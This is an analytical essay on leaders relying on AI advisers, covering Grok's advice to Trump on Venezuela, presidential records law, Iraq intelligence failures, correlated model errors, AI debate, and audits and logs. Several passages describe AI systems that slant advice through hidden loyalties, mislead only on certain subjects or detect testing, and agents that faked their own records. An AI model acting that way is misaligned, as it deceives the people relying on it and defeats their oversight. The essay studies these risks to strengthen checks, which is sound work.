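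Exposure was almost immediate because Lee had shown everyone the answer. Na's charge was fair, since chatbots tend to adjust their answers to the wording of a question. But the two sides' answers were compatible, because Lee had asked about the law and Kim had asked about public confidence. A law can put an agency under the president, and his meetings with its chief can still make people doubt its independence.

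The politicians tested how Gemini's answers changed with the question, but this could not show whether the answers were legally correct. If Gemini had misread the Act, it might have misread it for the opposition too. Anyone could settle that by reading the Act, which is public. Lee would not have posted a secret intelligence assessment on X, and it would have been much harder to check.

### Ten months to ask for the records

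Nobody outside the White House could question Grok's answers to Trump about Venezuela until an official described the conversation to TIME.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump questions Grok in the Oval Office |
| 3 January 2026 | US forces seize Maduro |
| 1 October 2026 | TIME reports the conversation |
| 28 October 2026 | Raskin and Garcia write to Trump |
| 3 November 2026 | Midterm elections |
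| 11 November 2026 | Deadline for a briefing |
| 3 January 2027 | Democrats gain the power to subpoena |

In the letter, published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia argued that the questions Trump and his staff ask chatbots in their official work, and the answers they get, belong to the United States. They relied on the Presidential Records Act, which Congress passed in 1978 after Richard Nixon tried to keep control of his White House tapes. The two also objected that Trump had consulted Grok but not Congress before attacking Venezuela. They warned that unsecured chatbots could leak secrets and that chatbot makers could use their products to influence the president.

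According to MeriTalk, the Democrats asked whether the White House keeps logs of chatbot conversations, whether companies can store those conversations or train models on them, and what stops staff from entering classified information. International Business Times UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026) reports that the closed-door briefing was also to cover any occasions when Trump used a chatbot in front of people from outside government, such as Musk. These questions are useful, although the letter makes the case look stronger than it is. It cites the Chinese ship and the bombed Iranian school, but The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* notes that neither episode shows that Grok played any part in those military decisions.

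A White House official said the administration preserves all records required by law. This was a weaker commitment than it seemed, because the Justice Department had concluded in April that the Presidential Records Act was unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply" with it. The Spokesman-Review's *Justice Dept. says the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional* reports that the White House said at the time it would keep a rigorous records programme anyway. But its new guidance for staff covered only emails and text messages and didn't mention the president's own records, according to Polantz and Sneed (2026) in *Judge halts White House’s rollback of presidential records-retention policies*.

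In May, federal judge John Bates ordered White House staff to follow the Presidential Records Act, but his order did not cover Trump or Vice President JD Vance (CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*). Bates had found a substantial risk that the government was no longer fully complying for three kinds of record: those on personal devices, those the president or vice president creates himself, and those the president discards (Law&Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act*). If Trump typed his own questions to an AI on somebody's phone, the conversation could fall into at least two of these categories. The government appealed, and in October the appeals judges pressed its lawyer to say what limits there were on the president's authority over his papers (Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership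 Claim*).

It is unclear whether Raskin and Garcia got their briefing. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. KSL's *The Latest* reports that six days later the White House counsel, Will Scharf, warned Garcia that investigations meant only to abuse or frighten officials "may cross the line into blatant criminality". Garcia replied that Trump appeared to have something to hide.

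The two Democrats then turned mostly to other matters. The week after the deadline, Garcia sent letters telling 13 of Trump's relatives and allies to preserve documents. Texas Public Radio's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026) lists four subjects for the letters, none of them chatbots: the Trump family's business dealings, corporate corruption, misconduct at the Department of Homeland Security, and the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Such letters have no legal force until Democrats can issue subpoenas, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Family and Top Aides Get Notices* (2026).

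Raskin asked five agencies to preserve messages on apps such as Signal, which can delete them automatically. He alleged that officials had destroyed records on a large scale, and the agencies did not immediately respond (Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration use of encrypted messaging apps like Signal is scrutinized*, 2026). By late November, the technology scandal occupying Congress was Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what legislators say they will investigate, and its entries for the last week of November don't mention Grok.

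Democrats may still return to the subject. They will be able to subpoena the records exactly a year after the raid, and could ask xAI for a copy if the company kept one. But so far the warning has depended on one official who talked to one magazine, and Congress had many other warnings to respond to.

The letter came far too late to affect Trump's decision on Venezuela. It could in principle make him more careful with Grok, but he has reason to discount it. A president learns little from an opposition that attacks nearly everything he does, just as he would learn little from an adviser who raises the alarm in every crisis. Opponents who want to change a leader's mind need to bring him evidence he can check.

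### Iraq's missing weapons

In 2002 and 2003 the United States had a free press, many intelligence agencies, and an opposition that controlled the Senate for part of that time, yet it invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. The case shows how these protections can fail together when the evidence is secret, though it did not involve AI and was not clearly a case of capture.

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate that they had prepared in about three weeks. It concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme, and experts at the Energy Department doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. The public version of the estimate left out many of the caveats. Members of Congress could read the full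 version, but The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past its five-page summary. The Senate voted 77 to 23 to authorise war.

A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found that the president's daily briefs had been even more alarmist than the estimate. The briefs repeated the same few sources often enough to give the impression of many separate reports, and seemed designed to keep the president interested. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgements, but it was not authorized to examine how politicians used those judgements.

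Some newspapers repeated the error. In September 2002 The New York Times reported officials' claims about the aluminium tubes, and Vice President Dick Cheney cited the story on television the same day, which made a claim from inside the government look like independent reporting. In 2004 the paper's editors admitted that some of its coverage had not been as rigorous as it should have been. Reporters at Knight Ridder, a rival newspaper group, got much closer to the truth by talking to lower-ranking officials who had doubts, but their reporting had little effect on the decision to go to war.

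George W. Bush also had a good independent channel. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and could visit the suspected sites. On 7 March 2003 the head of the UN's nuclear agency told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began within two weeks. If Bush had mainly wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, the findings might not have changed his decision, and by the working test he would have kept control of it. He did say in 2004 that removing Saddam had been right even though nobody had found the weapons.

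Saddam was badly informed too. *Saddam's Delusions* (Woods, Lacey and Murray, 2006), which draws on captured documents and interviews with Iraqi officials, describes generals who lied to him about the state of his forces because telling him the truth was dangerous. He doubted until very late that the Americans would march on Baghdad. A free press did not prevent Bush's disastrous mistake, but Americans learned of it within two years and could vote on it. Iraqis had no way to correct Saddam's mistakes before the invasion destroyed his government.

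Parliament can prevent such a mistake if the government consults it in time. In August 2013 Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action against Syria, which had used chemical weapons. The Commons refused by 285 votes to 272, partly because members remembered Iraq, and Cameron accepted the result. Whether or not they were right, members heard the case and voted before any aircraft took off. But a public debate would have ruined Trump's raid on Caracas, which depended on surprise, and a missile warning leaves no time for debate.

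### Leaders who ignore the press and people who buy it

Accurate news doesn't help a leader who prefers other sources. On 3 December 2024 Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly and the election commission. He later said that the commission's computers were vulnerable to hacking and questioned election results. Similar claims were popular on right-wing YouTube channels that he reportedly watched. South Korean courts had already rejected such claims, and Yoon could have read about the rulings in the press.

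The protections that worked in South Korea were those that can stop a leader. Within about three hours of President Yoon's declaration of martial law, 190 legislators voted unanimously to end it, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. They could act because he had announced martial law on television and it obviously threatened them. If a leader signs a hundred slanted but ordinary orders, legislators have no single, obvious threat to vote down.

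A government or an adviser with money can also try to pay the press to stay silent. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) shows why this costs more when there are many independent outlets. Suppose five newspapers learn of a scandal, and a paper that prints it alone will earn 10 million dollars. If the government has silenced four of them, the fifth will want at least 10 million to keep quiet. The same is true of each paper, so silencing all five costs at least 50 million. If one person owns all five, that owner can sell the exclusive only once, and the total falls to 10 million.

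Peru shows how an adviser can bribe much of the press and still be exposed by a station he has not bought. Vladimiro Montesinos, President Alberto Fujimori's adviser and the effective head of his intelligence service, bribed judges, politicians and television owners in the 1990s and kept detailed records. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) found that he typically paid a television owner about a hundred times as much as a politician. He did not buy Channel N, a small cable station. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and Fujimori was out of office within about ten weeks. Peruvian courts later convicted Fujimori of corruption too, so he was not an innocent victim of his adviser.

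### When everyone asks the same model

The newspapers in Besley and Prat's model already know about the scandal. But if journalists looked for stories with the same AI that advises the leader, it might be able to hide a scandal without bribing anyone. Suppose all five papers receive a leak of 50,000 government documents and ask that AI which ones matter. If it ranks the important memo low, none of them will find the story.

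Many journalists already use AI. *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* (Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher, 2025) surveyed just over 1,000 British journalists in late 2024 and found that 56 percent used it for work at least once a week. They most often used it for transcription, which leaves them to decide what is newsworthy. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell and colleagues, 2025) ran detection software on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 newspapers published in the summer of 2025, and classed about 9 percent as partly or wholly written by AI. The software makes some mistakes, and AI-written articles can be accurate. But AI writing was more common in smaller local papers, and local papers mattered most in Besley and Burgess's study.

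Legislators are adopting chatbots too. In September 2025 the US House of Representatives announced a trial of Microsoft's Copilot for up to 6,000 staff. The dispute in Seoul shows that opposition politicians will also quote a chatbot when it helps their case. But nobody seems to have measured how often a leader, his opponents and the press depend on the same model for the same question.

Much of the protection survives if people still collect facts that no model has. A reporter who finds an empty granary, or an inspector who visits a factory, adds new evidence even if a chatbot edits the report, whereas an editorial that a model writes from government press releases adds almost none. Newsrooms and parliaments could therefore use AI heavily for writing and still be a good check on a leader's adviser, as long as people choose what to investigate.

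### Better judgment or less damage

The most useful protection for a leader's judgment is regular contact with people who want to prove him wrong. A British prime minister answers questions in the Commons nearly every week that it sits. If his AI adviser's memo leaves out an offer of talks, he can still learn about it when an opposition member who has read about the offer asks why he hasn't accepted it. His staff also have to prepare for such questions, which gives them a reason to look beyond the memo.

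An American president can choose which reporters to talk to and go for weeks without a hostile question. If he also distrusts the press and fills his staff with people who agree with him, he may be about as badly informed as many dictators. A dictator who tolerates newspapers could even be better informed on some local matters. The main difference is that the president's critics can usually keep talking without going to prison, so he can start listening to them whenever he likes.

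Courts, legislatures and elections do little to improve a leader's judgment, but they can limit the harm a captured leader does. To get a law passed, a budget approved or a long war sustained, an AI adviser would have to influence many people besides the president. But a president can order a strike or a raid alone, and outsiders learn about these decisions last.

Elections limit how long an adviser can steer any one leader, but they may not remove the adviser. A defeated president's ministers leave with him, while the software that summarised his intelligence reports is likely to stay because the agencies depend on it. His successor is more likely to spot a problem if he can see what the system told the last president. American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026) describes a brief in which 25 former national security officials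 support the Presidential Records Act, arguing that it protects a president's power by giving him his predecessor's records. American Oversight is one of the groups suing the government. The officials were writing mainly about conversations with foreign leaders, but their argument applies just as well to conversations with a chatbot.

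## What rulers can do to test AI advice

A president needs to know whether to trust an AI system's advice before he acts on it. To test the advice, he can consult rival advisers, have AI systems argue in front of him, keep analysts who work without AI, or find out more about the system.

### Rival advisers

In the earlier troop example, the adviser always wants to send 5,000 more troops than a revolt requires. Suppose the ruler adds a second adviser with the same bias, questions the two separately, and acts on the lower figure. If one of them tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the ruler ignores the higher figure. But if both add 5,000, both get what they want. They can do this without conspiring, and two copies of one AI system might well do so, since the models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested usually reported the true number plus their bias.

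In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) proved that when advisers speak one after the other, consulting a second never helps if he is biased in the same direction as the first, and always helps if he is biased in the opposite direction. An army that wants too many troops and a treasury that wants too few each have a reason to challenge the other's figure. The ruler won't learn exactly how many troops he needs if each speaks only once, but he may if they can also rebut each other. Very strong biases are still a problem, and Krishna and Morgan (1999) warned in an earlier version of the paper that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value".

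A ruler can do better if his decision has several parts. Suppose he must also decide how much grain to send to the province. The army's only bias is towards more troops, and the treasury's only bias is towards less grain. He can ask the treasury about troops and the army about grain, and neither has a reason to mislead him. *Multiple referrals and multidimensional cheap talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that advisers can nearly always reveal everything in such cases, however much their interests conflict with the ruler's. This works if their biases point in different directions, so it fails with two copies of one model, which share the same biases. The ruler may not need to know the biases exactly. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) allowed for uncertainty about both their direction and their size. It found that whenever full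 revelation is possible, it is also possible with only small punishments for small deviations by an adviser.

Rivals can also investigate each other's claims. In the example of the pre-emptive strike, an adviser that always wanted a strike chose an inquiry in which half the alarms were false. A rival that never wanted a strike would gain by investigating those alarms, because it could expose the false ones, but it couldn't hide anything the first adviser had revealed. If each can run any inquiry it likes, they will keep adding evidence until the ruler knows the truth, and he will decide correctly in all 100 crises instead of 70.

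Whether competing AI advisers reveal more to a ruler depends on what each can investigate. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) found that competition can increase or reduce the information that advisers reveal. It also showed that competing advisers always reveal at least as much as colluding ones if, roughly, each can add to whatever the others reveal. A second AI system that can't open the first one's files would probably fail this condition.

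Wu and Ye found in a laboratory experiment that two competing persuaders revealed more in total than one, but their participants didn't have to pay for information. Kartik, Lee and Suen, in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, show that when information is costly and experts can hide it, each may gather less because the others are also looking. One biased expert can then be better than several. Having a rival won't make an AI system gather less information, but a ministry might stop paying for its own investigation if it knows another ministry is running one.

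### When advisers make the same mistakes

Several honest advisers can mislead a ruler if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. In the middle row of the table, they give one shared answer to half the questions and answer the other half independently.

| How the errors are related | Majority is wrong | All three are wrong |
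|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Shared half the time | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Always shared | 10% | 10% |

Hiring more advisers can't eliminate the errors they share. If they share an answer half the time, even a thousand of them will give a wrong majority at least 5 percent of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) describes such a minimum error rate for majority votes. It also analyses 174,384 votes by 28 language models and finds that a calculation allowing for shared errors predicted the results of AI committees much better than one that assumed errors were independent.

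Real models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On another, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

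*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, in a study of 130 models. When one model graded another's answers, it gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A ruler who asks one AI system to check another may therefore get approval for the errors he wanted to catch.

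Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. (The middle row of the table has a correlation of 0.5.) The usual formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated judges are worth is

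n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation),

which gives about 1.4 for these three. If they had been independent, their majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time. It was actually right 93 percent of the time, hardly better than one of them alone.

A majority vote among AI models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. Combining numerical estimates can also add little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 estimates from different small models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

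Some of these shared errors may come from wrong official answers, which make every good model appear to make the same mistake. This matters most for very accurate models because they make few real mistakes. Hard questions also cause shared errors, even when models have no common bias. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that three copies of one Claude model were all wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as independent models would be, but that most of this excess came from some cases being harder than others. Mixing different models removed only the rest of the excess. Most of these tests used questions with fixed answers, so they show little about which options different models would leave out of a memo.

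Disagreement between AI advisers is more useful to a ruler than agreement, because he can use it to choose which questions to give his analysts. If he acts only on unanimous answers and the three advisers in the table are independent, about one unanimous answer in 730 will be wrong. If they share answers half the time, about one in 17 will be wrong.

Mixing strong and weak models gives more independence but can reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller ones, the eleven were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but their majority was right slightly less often than the majority of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second set of questions, where those three were much less accurate, the mixed group did better.

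### Making AI systems argue

In an AI debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a judge, who may know much less than they do, decides between them. Researchers proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, hoping that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. If it is, a ruler could judge a debate without being able to work out the answer himself.

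Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared AI debate with a single AI adviser in a study of 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true, and the participant could question both. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. Debate raised the share of correct judgements from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. With a single adviser, the share went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. When people started out right and the single adviser argued against them, 49.3 percent were still right at the end.

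*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 people and little-known scientific topics. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Guessing would give 50 percent, so people were only a little more accurate than chance after debate. The single-adviser group started at 51.3 percent, so part of the gain from debate may reflect the debate group's unusually low start.

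Both studies probably make the single adviser look worse than a real one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that an adviser forced to defend answers it would have rejected is an artificially weak comparison. In the paper's experiments, one AI system proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second, the critic, was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker AI system judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the judge mostly treated the objections as testimony and summarised them.

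A single independent critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. This is consistent with Krishna and Morgan's result, because their advisers were biased, whereas these critics were free to say what they found. A ruler who suspects only honest mistakes can therefore ask for one critique and have an aide check it. If he suspects that his advisers have aims of their own, he has more reason to let them answer each other.

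The judge's weaknesses also matter. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater exploited a bias in human judgment, for example by being more verbose. Of the judges who didn't base their decision on inconsistencies in a debater's story, 63 percent sided with the debater exploiting the bias, compared with two of the eight who did, though eight people are too few to prove much.

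Several judges may do better than one. In Carro and colleagues' study, combining people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Having people discuss the debate before voting did not improve accuracy. A ruler could have five aides read a debate, decide separately and say how sure they are. Replacing the aides with AI judges is riskier. Debate made GPT-5.2 significantly more accurate as a judge, but had no significant effect on most of the other leading models when they judged without instructions about what to believe.

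Debate may become less reliable as AI systems become more capable than their judges. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimates that debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time if the system were 400 points stronger than its overseer on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. A chess player with that advantage would expect to win about ten points for every one the opponent won. The estimate comes from simple games and a theoretical model, so it is a rough guide at best.

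A debate also covers only the options that someone proposes. If two systems argue over whether to blockade a port or do nothing, neither has to mention offering talks. The ruler can reduce this problem by telling each system to propose an option the other has missed, but two copies of one model may miss the same options.

### People who see the raw data

Human analysts can discover an omission if they start from the files rather than from the AI system's summary, as happened with the Chinese ship. They should write down their own conclusions before reading the summary. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to help human judges once they have seen an answer from an AI system they know is usually right.

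A government can test an AI system's advice by having analysts study a random sample of the same questions from scratch. If the system makes 1,000 recommendations a year and slants a tenth of them, a sample of 50 is almost certain to include at least one slanted recommendation. If it slants one in a hundred, the chance is only about 40 percent. The selection has to be secret as well as random, since officials who know which files analysts will check can take extra care with them. The government also needs analysts who still practise working without AI.

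Officials can also ask the system questions whose answers they already know. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of these questions to learn how accurate each model is and which mistakes several models share. The answers must not be in the models' training data, so a government might use the secret results of an old operation or something that happened last week. This works well for routine errors but badly for a system that misleads the ruler only about war, or that can tell when it is being tested. Mixing the test questions with ordinary work makes them harder to recognise.

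How a ruler organises his advisers affects whether any of this reaches him. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, argues that leaders often start disastrous conflicts because they fail to bring together what their own officials know or could easily find out. In what he calls integrated institutions, the diplomatic, defence and intelligence agencies all have a say and share information openly with each other. Leaders with fragmented or siloed institutions get less complete and less accurate information. According to Columbia University's China and the World Program, Jost supports this with data from many countries and detailed studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States.

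In ChinaTalk's interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost describes how Mao Zedong, Deng Xiaoping and Lyndon Johnson gradually cut themselves off from the systems that gathered information for them. Deng then misjudged his 1979 war with Vietnam, as Johnson had misjudged his in the 1960s.

Leaders choose their own institutions, so it is hard to tell whether open institutions prevent reckless wars. A cautious leader might set up open institutions and also avoid such wars, even if the institutions made no difference. Open institutions also aren't enough on their own. American agencies shared their work on Iraq's weapons in 2002 and still reached the wrong conclusion. Jost's argument depends on agencies competing as well as sharing information. If the foreign ministry, the army and the intelligence service all draft their advice with the same AI system, they may share everything but rarely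 disagree.

### Knowing the adviser

A ruler can also try to ensure that the system itself is trustworthy, for example by having the state build its own. A state-owned model can't serve a foreign company, and no vendor can change its instructions overnight. But someone in the government then chooses its training data and instructions, and the ruler has to trust that person instead. Most countries also can't match the leading companies, so their rulers would have to accept weaker advice. A government can instead keep a copy of an openly available model on its own computers, which protects it against later changes but not against anything already in the model.

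Outside auditors can test a model before a government uses it, but they are more likely to find a widespread fault than a narrow one. If a hidden loyalty affects a model's answers on only one of 10,000 subjects, an auditor who tests 500 at random has a 5 percent chance of including that subject. Access to the training data and the model's inner workings could improve those odds, but the developer may refuse it. An audit covers only the version tested. xAI changed Grok's behaviour by editing its instructions, so a government has to check that the model and instructions it uses are the ones that passed.

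Logs can help the ruler's staff find faults that an audit misses. A useful log records every question and answer, the documents the system opened, and the version of the model and its instructions. Staff can then ask the same question again with the opposite slant, or read some of the documents that the system left out. A log would also expose an aide who asked five times and passed on only the answer he liked. The log has to be stored where neither the aide nor the AI system can edit it, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own records. A log that nobody reads protects the ruler only if the people around him believe that someone might read it.

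Labelling an AI-written report takes much less work than any of these. A label could have prompted officials to check the claim about the Chinese ship before aircraft took off. But when nearly every report involves some AI, a label reading only "produced with AI" will soon mean nothing. A more useful label would state which steps AI carried out and whether a person had compared the conclusion with the original evidence. Even a good label may not make readers sceptical enough, just as knowing about the bank's interest didn't protect people in Greubel and colleagues' experiment.

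### Protection that a ruler may refuse

Many of these remedies give other people knowledge they could use against the ruler. Analysts who can show that his AI adviser was wrong can also show that he was wrong to follow it. A log that helps him catch a slanted answer can also prove that he ignored a warning.

Jost sees the same trade-off in older institutions. Those that inform a leader best also give officials the power to punish him, so many leaders choose worse information and more political safety. Suppose a ruler considers losing office 200 times as bad as making one bad decision. If independent analysts would prevent ten bad decisions a year, he will still refuse them if he thinks they raise his yearly risk of losing office by more than 5 percentage points. A secure ruler can ignore that risk, but one who already avoids able viziers for fear of betrayal probably can't, even though he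 has the greatest need for someone to contradict his AI adviser.

An insecure ruler may therefore prefer buying a second AI system to consulting human advisers, who could testify against him or back a rival for his job. He can also tell himself that he has consulted widely. But if the second system shares the first one's errors, it will mostly make him more confident in them.
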